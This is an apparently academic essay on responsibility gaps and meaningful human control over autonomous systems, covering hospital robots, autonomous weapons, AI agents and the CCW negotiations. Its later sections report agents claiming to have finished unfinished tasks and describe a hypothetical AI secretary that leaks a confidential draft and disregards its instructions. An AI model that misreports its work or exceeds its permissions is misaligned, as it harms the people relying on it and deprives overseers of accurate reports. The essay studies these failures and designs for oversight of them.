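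| | Accurate enough? | Enough staff to supervise it? | Easy to stop? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee, by majority on each requirement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the committee buys the robot, although every member thinks it should not. If the robot then hurts someone, each member can truthfully say they were against buying it. List would say that the decision belongs to the committee, or to the hospital.

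Miller treats collective responsibility as joint responsibility, in which each person is responsible for their own contribution and, together with the others, for the outcome. He rejects responsibility that belongs to a group over and above its members. He set out this view in *Collective Moral Responsibility* (2006) and applies it to weapons in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025).

His example is a drone strike. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from close-up video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They are jointly morally responsible for the death. Institutional responsibility may be arranged differently. For example, only the commander may officially answer for it.

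Miller could say that the three committee members bought the robot jointly, because they knew the voting rule and any of them could have asked the others whether they really wanted to go ahead. This is convincing for three people in one room, but less so for a large organisation where nobody sees all the votes and the people who wrote the rules left years ago. List's view has an advantage in that case because the organisation still exists, and a court can fine it or a regulator can withdraw its licence.

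Wood (2024) argues that, for military systems, at least one person will almost always be plainly responsible for the decision to deploy and its consequences. That does not guarantee that anyone will hold them to account. Adam Mickiewicz University summarises an article arguing that philosophers have paid too little attention to how real armies assign responsibility and to the incentives commanders face.

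In *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, Hormio takes a position between List's and Miller's, arguing that an organisation need not be a moral agent for people to blame it appropriately, because it can hold and express moral positions of its own. On this view, a patient's family could blame the hospital without first settling whether a hospital can recognise moral reasons.

List extends his argument to machines and thinks an AI system could, in principle, meet the three conditions for responsibility. Others had already compared AI systems with companies, and Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, had objected that the two differ in ways that make one a poor model for the other. One difference, which Miller mentions and List acknowledges, is that a company is partly made up of people, whereas people only design and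 run a machine. One can therefore hold the hospital responsible without holding its robot responsible.

Even if List is right about hospitals, a hospital cannot meet the tracing condition, which requires a human being. Keeping this requirement makes practical sense because a particular person still has to notice that the robot ignores cancellations and do something about it, even though the threat of a fine may motivate the hospital's managers to prevent harm.

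### What the institution has to supply

Miller points out that institutions can create responsibilities by redesigning roles. The hospital could make a senior pharmacist responsible for the robot's medicine round, so that one person knows the robot's limits and expects to answer for its conduct. But a pharmacist without the means to do the job would be a new moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

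The first of these means is training, which has to cover both parts of the tracing condition. The pharmacist needs to see the robot fail, preferably in a staged test, and to know which failures they will have to explain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend new kinds of training and licensing for users, and research into whether people are able and motivated to do what their role requires.

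The pharmacist also needs the authority to take the robot off a ward or refuse a software update, even if the medicine round then finishes late. The manufacturer must tell the pharmacist about known faults and explain each update, and nurses must report near misses to the pharmacist. According to Elish, the operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it.

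Finally, the hospital needs records. List endorses a proposal by the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would continuously log a robot's sensor data and internal state, as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. Here, the log would show that the robot read the right wristband and opened the drawer, but not who decided to check prescriptions only at loading, who bought the robot knowing this, or whether anybody objected. The manufacturer and the hospital have to record those decisions, with names, dates and what each person knew at the time. The pharmacist's successor will need the same records and training before the robot's next round, or nobody in the hospital will meet the tracing condition for a while.

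## Whether loss of control leaves no one responsible

Records and training help an investigator only if a person's decision explains what the machine did. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that there may be no such person when machines keep learning while they work.

Normally, the operator is responsible if a machine behaves as its operating manual describes, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that learn from the building's traffic. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. No operator told the lifts to do this, and the maker couldn't have predicted it because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. They learn by trial and error, so they will make mistakes even if a mathematician can prove that waiting times will eventually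 become as short as possible.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to weapons. He imagines an unmanned aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the army of this risk, and they built the aircraft to make choices they could not predict. The commander sent it out but did not choose its target. Sparrow thinks putting the machine on trial makes no sense unless it can suffer, since otherwise nobody can punish it.

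In numbered steps, the argument that Matthias and Sparrow share is:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning machine does.
3. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
4. Therefore, nobody is to blame for the harm a learning machine does.
5. Some of this harm calls for blame.
6. Therefore, learning machines create responsibility gaps.

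Neither of them states premise 5 separately, but they need it because harm often occurs without anyone being to blame. In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost.

Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to adapt its moral practice and laws. Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths. He did not apply this conclusion to the weapons of 2007, which he compared to artillery shells that may land in the wrong place.

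### Whether blame requires control

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, disputes premise 1. It gives the example of a driver who knows they have epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but is responsible because they knew the risk and chose to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon.

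Sparrow could reply that the driver had control when deciding whether to drive. But the commander also had control when deciding whether to use the weapon. Premise 2 is false of most machines if "control" includes earlier decisions like these, and premise 1 is false if it means only control during the event. The argument works only if a single meaning of "control" makes both premises true, and such a meaning is hard to find.

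Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be responsible for them. He says that when child armies kill civilians, nobody is in control and nobody is responsible. The Cambridge chapter uses the same example but says that the officer who armed the child is responsible, because the officer knowingly started something that could not then be controlled. The chapter's view is more plausible, although Sparrow is right that it would be unfair to treat the officer as if they had ordered each killing. The officer is to blame for arming a child and exposing civilians to the risk, which is a grave wrong in itself.

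Sparrow considers programmers and commanders one at a time, whereas Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks for responsibility across the whole military chain of command. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. He is right that statistics are no guarantee against errors, even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, but a maker who has such statistics knows roughly what risk it is imposing on people. A responsibility gap could remain if nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm, as the Cambridge chapter accepts.

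Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, defends premise 2 by defining autonomy strictly. He says a robot was not truly autonomous if the manufacturer had any input into what it did on a particular occasion. This protects the premise, but the premise then applies to very little. Champagne writes that nobody has yet built robots that make their own decisions in this sense, and Matthias's lifts surely do not.

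Premise 3 has fewer critics. Sparrow admits that a future machine might really suffer, but adds that armies would then have no reason to build it. Armies want robots so that soldiers don't have to die, but people would have to mourn the destruction of such a machine as they mourn a soldier's death.

### Harm that calls for no blame

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are blameless, so premise 5 is false of them, and that designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest.

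Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) develop this view further in *Artificial agents*. They think that writers often reach premise 5 by a mistaken comparison. Sparrow says that a human who bombed the surrendering soldiers would immediately face a war crimes charge, and infers that something is wrong if nobody faces one when a machine does it. But a machine that cannot grasp moral reasons is more like a young child than an adult, and we don't assume that someone must be to blame when a toddler breaks a vase. This weakens Sparrow's inference, but whoever deployed the machine may still be to blame, just as an adult may be for leaving a toddler alone with a vase.

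They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So wherever blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, and there is no gap. Defenders of the idea could reject the second step, since a person who has lost all their money still seems to have a reason to repay a debt. They could also keep to the more cautious definition, on which blame need only *seem* to be called for. This avoids the contradiction but leaves open whether blame really is called for.

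### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp believe the real problem is instead a control gap. In the 2024 version, an agent has a control gap if its actual causal control is less than the moral control it ought to have or imitate. Moral control, their broader term for guidance control, is the ability to respond to moral reasons. A medicine robot doesn't have this ability, but its makers can build it to behave as if it did.

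Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain how much control is enough by comparing two drivers. A drunk driver imposes an unacceptable risk on other people. A sober and careful driver who crashes because of sudden sun glare imposed an acceptable risk, even if the crash was terrible. A machine has a control gap if it imposes more risk than is morally acceptable for that type of agent. They add that a machine may have to be safer than a human, because people forgive some human weaknesses that engineers can avoid building into a machine.

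On this account, the hospital robot that ignores cancelled orders has a control gap from its first day on the ward if the risk is unacceptable. The gap exists even if no pharmacist cancels an order for a year. An inspector can look for a control gap before the robot carries any medicine, while an investigation into blame usually starts after someone falls ill.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks infer a "duty of moral control", which is a duty to prevent control gaps and to close any that exist. They call it a second-order duty because its purpose is to put an agent in a position to meet its other duties, such as not injuring anyone. For machines, the duty falls on the people who design, make and regulate them. They can fulfil it in four ways:

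- They can turn the machine into a moral agent, if that ever becomes possible.
- They can give its operators meaningful human control.
- They can add safety barriers, which either prevent an accident or limit the damage.
- They can restrict where and how it works, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

Only one of these methods involves an operator. A second check at the bedside that kept the drawer shut after every cancellation could close the hospital robot's control gap without requiring the nurse to do anything.

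Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a control gap in a machine results from a failure by the people behind it. This seems too strong. A danger may appear only after years of use, even if the makers tested for everything anyone could have expected. They would then have an excuse for the early harm, but not for leaving the gap open once they knew about it.

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A *control misalignment* is a fault in how control is distributed. The proposal separates the investigator's task from the designer's. Better records may reveal which engineer left out the second check, but they won't stop the robot from opening its drawer without it.

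### Four gaps

So far the dispute has been about blame, but gaps can arise in other kinds of responsibility too. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps and argue that even machines that do not learn can contribute to them.

**Culpability** is blameworthiness for doing wrong. A culpability gap occurs when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. For example, an automated car may depend on a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, several public agencies and data from other drivers, and it may be that none of these people or organizations could have foreseen a particular crash.

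**Moral accountability** is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient why the diagnosis is cancer. Companies can cause the same problem by keeping their software secret.

**Public accountability** is the duty of public bodies to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question them. Officials who used to decide individual cases now often depend on programmers and data analysts, whose work is harder for the public to examine. Some American states used private contractors' systems to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes.

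**Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals before anything goes wrong. A gap arises if people do not know they have this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For instance, soldiers may know they must use a new weapon lawfully but have too little training to resist pressure from their superiors to misuse it.

Suppose the engineers in the invented hospital example knew that orders could change during a delivery and left out the second check to save time. They are to blame, so there is no culpability gap. The log shows why the drawer opened, so the staff can explain it to the patient. But the hospital is public, and its contract forbids it to disclose how the software works or who approved it. When the city council asks why the hospital bought this robot, nobody is allowed to answer, so there is a gap in public accountability. There was also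 a gap in active responsibility from the beginning, because the engineers assumed that preventing such errors was the ward's job.

A different robot might learn for itself which patients to visit first. One morning it reaches a patient forty minutes late, and the delay causes harm. The makers had tested it carefully and nobody acted badly, so nobody is to blame. The nurse cannot tell the patient why the robot chose that route, which is a gap in moral accountability. Public accountability is intact, because the hospital has published the test results and its reasons for buying the robot, and its managers answer the council's questions. Active responsibility is also intact, because a senior pharmacist was watching for late doses and had the authority to change the robot's settings.

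These cases need different remedies. The hospital with the secret contract needs a better contract, and software that explains its choices would not help it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise "solutionism", the belief that new technical or legal tools can close responsibility gaps by themselves.

### Whether a gap would matter

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but says we need not worry much about them. Champagne replies that this position is inconsistent. He thinks the phrase "responsibility gap" already implies a problem, because responsibility is a good thing and a gap means that it is missing. Similarly, a hurricane far out at sea may trouble nobody, but calling it a calamity that is no problem for anyone would be a contradiction.

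Königs had anticipated this. According to Champagne, he said that if people define responsibility gaps as a problem, then his view is that there are no such gaps. Champagne would count that as progress. But it doesn't matter much which of them is right about the word, because the question remains whether anything bad follows when nobody is to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can expect to escape blame have less incentive to be careful, that victims may be less likely to get compensation, and that the public may look for a scapegoat. On incentives, Königs replies that manufacturers, programmers and operators are still to blame if they were negligent, reckless or malicious. This is a good answer where negligence has a settled meaning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to a similar argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges that sometimes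 collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Engineers largely agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers still dispute what it means for AI.

The Cambridge chapter considers two purposes of holding people responsible. One is prevention, which a programmer may achieve by repairing the fault, without anyone being punished. The other is to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral can also do, although it doesn't tell the family why the victim died. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were, even when the dead were enemy soldiers. He says that killing without anyone accepting responsibility treats the enemy like vermin.

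### Owing an answer without being at fault

Baum and colleagues propose a form of responsibility, strict moral answerability, that could give a family some of what Sparrow asks for. It builds on earlier work by one of them, Maximilian Kiener. Under this proposal, a person whose role requires them to guard against a type of harm must answer to those affected if that harm occurs, even if the person did nothing wrong. The answer may be a justification, which shows that the conduct was right, or an excuse, which admits a fault but shows why blame would be unfair. Blame is appropriate only if the person can offer neither.

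Suppose the research leader in their example has given her AI secretary sensible instructions and reviewed its work every week. It still leaks a confidential draft, in an exchange she had no reason to expect from its record. She isn't to blame, but she owes the draft's author an explanation of what she told the secretary to protect, how she checked its work and what she will change.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid, and someone who couldn't foresee a leak had no opportunity to stop it. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. By taking them, she was already responding to the reasons against leaking drafts, so it makes sense to ask her about those reasons afterwards.

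Demanding an explanation is also less severe than blaming someone. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand (2023) imagine that you suddenly slap a friend. Your friend may reasonably ask why, and "I had a seizure" would be a complete answer. Van de Poel and Sand hold that a reasonable suspicion that you were in control justifies the question, but blame requires that you actually were. Baum and colleagues go further. They think the research leader still owes an answer even when everyone already knows that she took proper care.

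This is fair if she accepted the role, had real power to take precautions and gets a fair hearing. It is less fair to a nurse whose hospital assigned her to a robot without training her or giving her any say in its settings. Having to explain a patient's injury can also damage a career, and people who want someone to blame may not listen to the excuse. An institution should therefore demand explanations from those who could have reduced the risk. It should ask them about their own precautions, because nobody can fairly expect a ward pharmacist, for example, to reconstruct every calculation inside a learning machine.

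Baum and colleagues borrow the word "strict" from law, where it describes responsibility that doesn't depend on intention, recklessness or negligence. Strict legal liability, however, typically leads to compensation or a penalty. A hospital's insurer can pay a patient without explaining anything, and a pharmacist who owes no money can still give a full explanation. Baum and colleagues treat who should pay as a separate question. They also deny that responsibility is a fixed amount to divide up, so the research leader and the company that supplied the agent may each owe a full answer for the same leak.

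### What control is for

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, observes that people praise human control as a way to secure safety, dignity and responsibility, but commonly do not say which purpose they mean. Davidovic thinks they must specify the purpose before they can decide how institutions should provide that control. The disputes about responsibility gaps show why, because an arrangement that serves one purpose may do nothing for another.

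Suppose nurses give the wrong medicine in 5 of every 10,000 deliveries, and a robot working alone does so in 1. At a hospital that makes 100,000 deliveries a year, switching to the robot would reduce errors from 50 to 10. If the purpose of control is safety, the robot may be under enough control with very little human involvement. Adding a nurse who taps "approve" forty times a shift would not help unless the nurse caught some of the remaining errors without blocking too many correct doses. The account of control gaps supports this conclusion as long as the remaining risk is acceptable, since it allows the makers to rely on barriers and restrictions.

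If the purpose of human control is to keep someone responsible, a low error rate isn't enough. Ten patients a year still receive the wrong medicine, and someone must be able to explain why the hospital accepted that risk and what it did to reduce it. A pharmacist who understands the robot and has authority over it could do this without standing at the bedside. A robot with the same error rate would not meet this requirement if the manufacturer kept its test results secret and nobody at the hospital had examined them.

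Respect for the people affected may require that a person make some decisions. A patient might reasonably want a person to decide whether to give them a sedative against their wishes, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, but few patients would mind a machine delivering vitamins. The demand for a human decision is much stronger with weapons. Sparrow would object to a weapon that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do if nobody could be responsible for its choice of targets. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would use it. More accurate sensors cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides already agree about the weapon's accuracy.

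The word "control" is also ambiguous about what people control. Robbins (2023), in *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, asks which humans matter in a given setting, whether each of them has the control they need, and whether they control a system's training data, its inputs or its outputs. At the hospital, the manufacturer determines what the robot learns from, the pharmacist determines what it carries, and the nurse can stop it at the bed. If a rule required only "human control", the hospital could comply by providing whichever of these three kinds was easiest. The rule should state what the control is for, who needs it and which decisions they must be able to change.

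## Whether control must be exercised at the moment of action

A rule about control must also specify when people exercise it. In the hypothetical hospital, the robot checks prescriptions only at loading, so the pharmacist's last chance to stop a dose comes before the robot leaves the pharmacy. If a nurse had to confirm each dose at the bedside, a person would decide just before the patient received it. The hospital could instead let the robot carry only drugs whose orders rarely change, with people making every decision earlier. Most of the debate about this choice concerns weapons, because nobody can undo a mistaken attack.

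### One decision for each attack, or one before launch

The philosopher Peter Asaro defended the stricter view in a 2012 article on banning autonomous weapons. He argued that people have a duty, in every case, not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged the killing morally and legally legitimate. He based this duty on two bodies of law. The law of armed conflict requires soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh expected harm to civilians against military gain, which Asaro takes to be judgments that only people can make. Human rights law protects life and due process, and a person killed because a sensor reading matched a profile has received no due process.

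Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks supports the same conclusion. The decision to attack has to come late because some of the facts it depends on appear late. For instance, a soldier may surrender a minute before the weapon arrives.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, replies that the law requires a lawful result but does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. An army can get that result with a sophisticated weapon, or by choosing carefully where and when to use a crude one. Roorda argues that we should examine the decision after which people can no longer influence the violence. People lose that influence when a sniper pulls the trigger, or when it is no longer feasible to reprogram a cruise missile in flight. They lose it at launch if a platform searches an area for enemy tanks and fires when it finds one, even though the shot may follow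 much later.

Whoever lets an attack pass that point must be satisfied that its effects will be lawful. According to Roorda, this person needs to know the present situation, how the weapon will behave, how the situation may change before the weapon takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If doubts remain, planners can name more specific targets, shrink the area, shorten the mission, gather more intelligence, choose another weapon or cancel the attack. Roorda notes that, paradoxically, a commander may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one, because the sophisticated weapon's behaviour is harder to predict.

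The hospital robot fails on the third item in Roorda's list, since an order can change between loading and delivery. The same item explains why limits on time and area matter so much for weapons. Suppose planners send a weapon to destroy armoured vehicles in an area with no civilian traffic at launch, and suppose it would mistake one kind of civilian truck for a target. If such trucks enter the area at random, once every 50 hours on average, the chance that at least one enters during a search of *t* hours is

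1 − e^(−t/50).

That is about 1 per cent for a half-hour search and 18 per cent for a ten-hour search. It rises to 55 per cent for a ten-hour search if the area is four times as large and has four times the traffic. The commander may have thought equally hard before each launch, but the decision determines much less of what happens in the last case than in the first.

Asaro would object even to the half-hour search, because nobody has judged the particular vehicle that the weapon destroys. Roorda answers that somebody has judged the type of vehicle, the place and the time. However, the NATO procedure he describes only partly supports this answer. It distinguishes specific targets that staff have already approved from targets that only belong to an approved type. When forces come across a target of the second kind, they collect more data on it and need approval from an authorised person before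 they attack. A weapon that searches for tanks by itself would skip this step. A commander might reasonably approve every tank in advance in an empty desert, but in a town, skipping the step could mean failing to notice a family sheltering beside the tank.

On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, neither rule holds in general. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on decides at the last moment but may not control anything. A system nobody is watching can still meet both the tracking and the tracing condition. But a careful procedure before launch cannot by itself make a weapon respond to what happens afterward, so an unsupervised weapon in unstructured surroundings fails their test.

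### What an F-16 pilot decides

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 military practitioners to show that current practice poorly fits the picture of a soldier who sees an enemy and decides to fire. Armies therefore follow Asaro's rule less closely than it may seem. In *Autonomous weapons*, a post for a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Ekelhof follows a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by GPS.

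Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the target compound, its coordinates, the aim points, an estimate of the harm to civilians, the recommended bombs, and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain at night. The pilot then flies to where the bombs can reach the compound. Normally the pilot would identify the target next, but in this weather the pilot typically does not see it and trusts the people who approved it. The compound doesn't move, so tracking it takes no effort. Because planners expect little harm to civilians, the pilot may strike without asking for permission again. A computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs guide themselves down. Afterwards the pilot can often report little more than that the bombs hit.

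The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses whether the attack is lawful. In a NATO operation, other people have made those decisions, some of them long before the attack.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of target the campaign may attack | The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body |
| What the campaign should achieve in military terms | The joint force commander, under the council's guidance |
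| Whether this compound is a lawful and useful target | Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander |
| Which weapon suits the target | Planning staff |
| When to release the bombs | The pilot, on a computer's suggestion |

Article 36 has said that pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without clear awareness, is not enough for meaningful human control. One could reply that the pilot does have such control, because the pilot knows what the target is and what the bombs will do to it. Ekelhof thinks we should ask whether the military organisation controls its critical decisions, rather than whether the pilot does. In practice, many people share that control at many stages.

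This undermines the claim that the last person to act is the one in control. A treaty that required a person to release every weapon would permit this mission but guarantee very little about it, because the choices that determined who might die came earlier. An investigator who looked only at the pilot would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Ekelhof stresses that the pilot's part is small but not negligible. In other missions, when a target turns up unexpectedly, a pilot may have to do much more to keep the attack lawful, sometimes after a briefing so short that it leaves out what kind of target it is.

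The case supports autonomous weapons less than it may seem to, because a JDAM flies to coordinates that people chose, whereas a weapon that selects its own target takes over part of the third decision in the table. If an army removed only the pilot from this mission, lawyers and a commander would still have examined the compound, but they would not have done so if the army had sent a weapon to find compounds for itself.

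Shared control also brings back the problem of many hands, since everyone in the chain may assume that someone else checked what matters. In this mission, the commander who approved the compound is more likely than the pilot to meet the tracing condition. Ekelhof quotes a warning in American air force doctrine that staff absorbed in daily detail can slide into "blind target servicing", working through a list and losing sight of what the attacks are for.

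An army can therefore also lose control long before anyone launches a weapon. Ekelhof reports an estimate that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. Armed forces have tended to introduce autonomous technology in intelligence work first. Software that proposes targets, as the American Maven system does, can shape the third decision in the table even if a person still releases every bomb. Ekelhof thinks such technology could also increase human control by giving staff a better understanding of the situation.

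### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard for all weapons. They start from three jobs that they think human control must always do. A person must act as a fail-safe, helping to stop a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack. A person must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility. And moral agents, meaning people, must take the decisions that affect others' lives, bodies and property. How much control these jobs require depends on the weapon and on how an army uses it. To compare arrangements, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale by Noel Sharkey, which runs roughly as follows:

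1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

The stricter levels apply by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. States may accept a looser level only for exceptions that they list in an international agreement, after concluding that the three jobs would still get done. C-RAM, the gun that shoots down incoming shells, is a natural candidate for the fourth level because it fires at objects, in defence, and too fast for a person to approve each shot. These reasons would not justify an exception for a weapon that searched a city for people.

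The default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, which makes sense when a mistake can kill someone, but it also makes the model depend on states agreeing about exceptions. The levels describe only who does what, which is one part of control. The F-16 mission belongs at the first level because people chose the compound and a person released the bombs, but that classification doesn't show whether they had good information. A tired analyst at the first level may also be a worse fail-safe than an alert operator at the fourth.

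In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum divide oversight into three periods (before, during and after deployment) and three layers. The technical layer covers the machine and its controls, the socio-technical layer covers its operators and their procedures, and the governance layer covers the institutions that supervise them, such as parliaments and courts. An institution can look for control mechanisms in each layer during each period, which gives nine places to look. When they compared the Dutch armed forces' existing instruments with this framework, they found two main gaps for autonomous weapons.

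A hospital could use the same grid for its robot, with staged cancellations to test it before deployment, a stop button during deployment, and a review of near misses afterwards. An empty box does not prove that control is missing, because a strong mechanism in one period may make up for a weak one in another. For example, a robot limited to carrying vitamins needs less watching. But some substitutions fail. A parliamentary inquiry after an attack can establish who approved it and change the rules for the next one, but it cannot protect the people already killed.

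A paper held at Hamburg University of Technology argues that a system can be meaningfully controlled even when it is outside anyone's immediate control, which is the general point behind both proposals.

### Setting limits for software agents in advance

A research leader gains nothing from an AI secretary if she has to approve each reply. Baum and colleagues therefore want most of her control to come before and after the agent acts. They build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. The more a machine does by itself, the less anyone can monitor it without losing the benefit, and people's attention drifts anyway. Supervisors then have to rely more on planning, teaching and learning.

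The research leader does her planning in what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, a written and revisable statement of the terms on which she delegates. It has four kinds of content, which for this agent might look like this:

- **Purposes:** keep her correspondence moving, and put supervision of students ahead of publicity.
- **Permissions:** the agent may decline meetings, but it may not send unpublished manuscripts to anyone outside the group.
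- **Considerations:** she has a duty to mentor her students and to protect collaborators' confidence, which should guide the agent where no rule fits.
- **Triggers for calling her:** a student whom the agent has turned down twice, a request unlike any it has met, or a sudden change in the pattern of its refusals.

The triggers matter most for the dispute about timing, because they return the decision to a human at the moment of action in the cases that need it. They work only if the agent, or a separate monitor, recognises such a case. The leader can easily write a trigger for a second refusal, but a trigger for "a request unlike any it has met" requires the software to detect when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

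Baum and colleagues describe three ways to make an agent follow its agenda. Developers can train the agent to respond to the agenda's reasons. They can also build restrictions into the agent, such as limits on its access to certain tools. Finally, the institution can set up barriers outside the agent, such as a mail server that blocks attachments to unknown addresses. These outside barriers hold even if the training fails.

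After each period of work, the leader reads what the agent did and revises the agenda. Suppose the agent forwarded a manuscript six times in a week, each time to a colleague who asked politely and had some reason to see it. She may then add a stricter confidentiality rule to the agenda. For this to work, the agenda must be able to include reasons and exceptions, she must be able to compare the agent's record with it, and her changes must reach the agent quickly. Baum and colleagues conclude that if current technology cannot meet these requirements for a high-risk task, the institution should wait before using an agent for it.

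They also classify what can go wrong, according to the stage at which it happens.

| Failure | Example with the secretary agent | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never writes down that students come before journalists | The leader |
| Translation | The system reduces "students first, unless a funder's deadline is near" to "students first" | The provider |
| Compliance | The system represents the instruction correctly, but the agent still turns students away | The provider |
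| Inspection | Nobody reads the week's refusals, or the record is too long for anyone to read | The leader in the first case, the provider in the second |

The classification is useful because any of the four can leave a student neglected, and rewriting the agenda would fix only the first. In practice the four will be hard to distinguish. An agent that turns students away may have misunderstood the instruction or ignored it, and an outsider may not be able to tell which. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who attacked agents in live use and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some of the agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, so an inspector should check the mailbox itself as well as the agent's account of it.

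One objection is that this proposal gives only an illusion of control. An institution could write an agenda, hold a weekly review and file the minutes without affecting what the agent does, and the files would make the agent's conduct look legitimate. Baum and colleagues accept this danger and do not think they can remove it, but they reply that three features of their proposal make an illusion easier to detect: an agenda made of reasons looks different from a checklist, reading a week's conduct as a whole differs from merely keeping records, and under strict answerability the leader owes an explanation for harm whether or not she carried out the procedures.

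The first two features help only if someone outside the arrangement checks, since a person who performs an empty ritual may well be satisfied with it. The third gives the leader a motive to check for herself, but owing an explanation doesn't give anyone control. She can check better with paired tests, like those for the hospital robot. She forbids something she previously allowed, sends a message that tempts the agent to do it, and sees whether its behavior changes. If it doesn't, her agenda wasn't controlling what the agent did.

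### What states have agreed

Governments have discussed the same choice for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the legal news site Jurist attributed to opposition from the United States, Russia and others. The conference instead gave its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

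Russia argued that the existing law of armed conflict already covers these weapons. Roorda had similarly argued in 2015 that the concept of meaningful human control was redundant given existing law and sound procedure. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, including those whose target parameters an operator set beforehand. It does not ban them as a class. It prohibits their use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires, and it lists measures that states "should" take:

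- a human in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations;
- those responsible limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon may make by itself;
- the weapon cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, including through learning while in use;
- people can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself;
- it operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

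These are close to the planning options that Roorda listed. None of them requires a person to judge each target. The fourth offers alternatives, so a weapon that nobody can recall might comply if it disabled itself after an hour.

Paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft required "human judgement and control", which Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep. By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier version but, according to a UN transcript, told the meeting it could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. According to another UN transcript, the experts' chair later told a preparatory committee that they had adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed.

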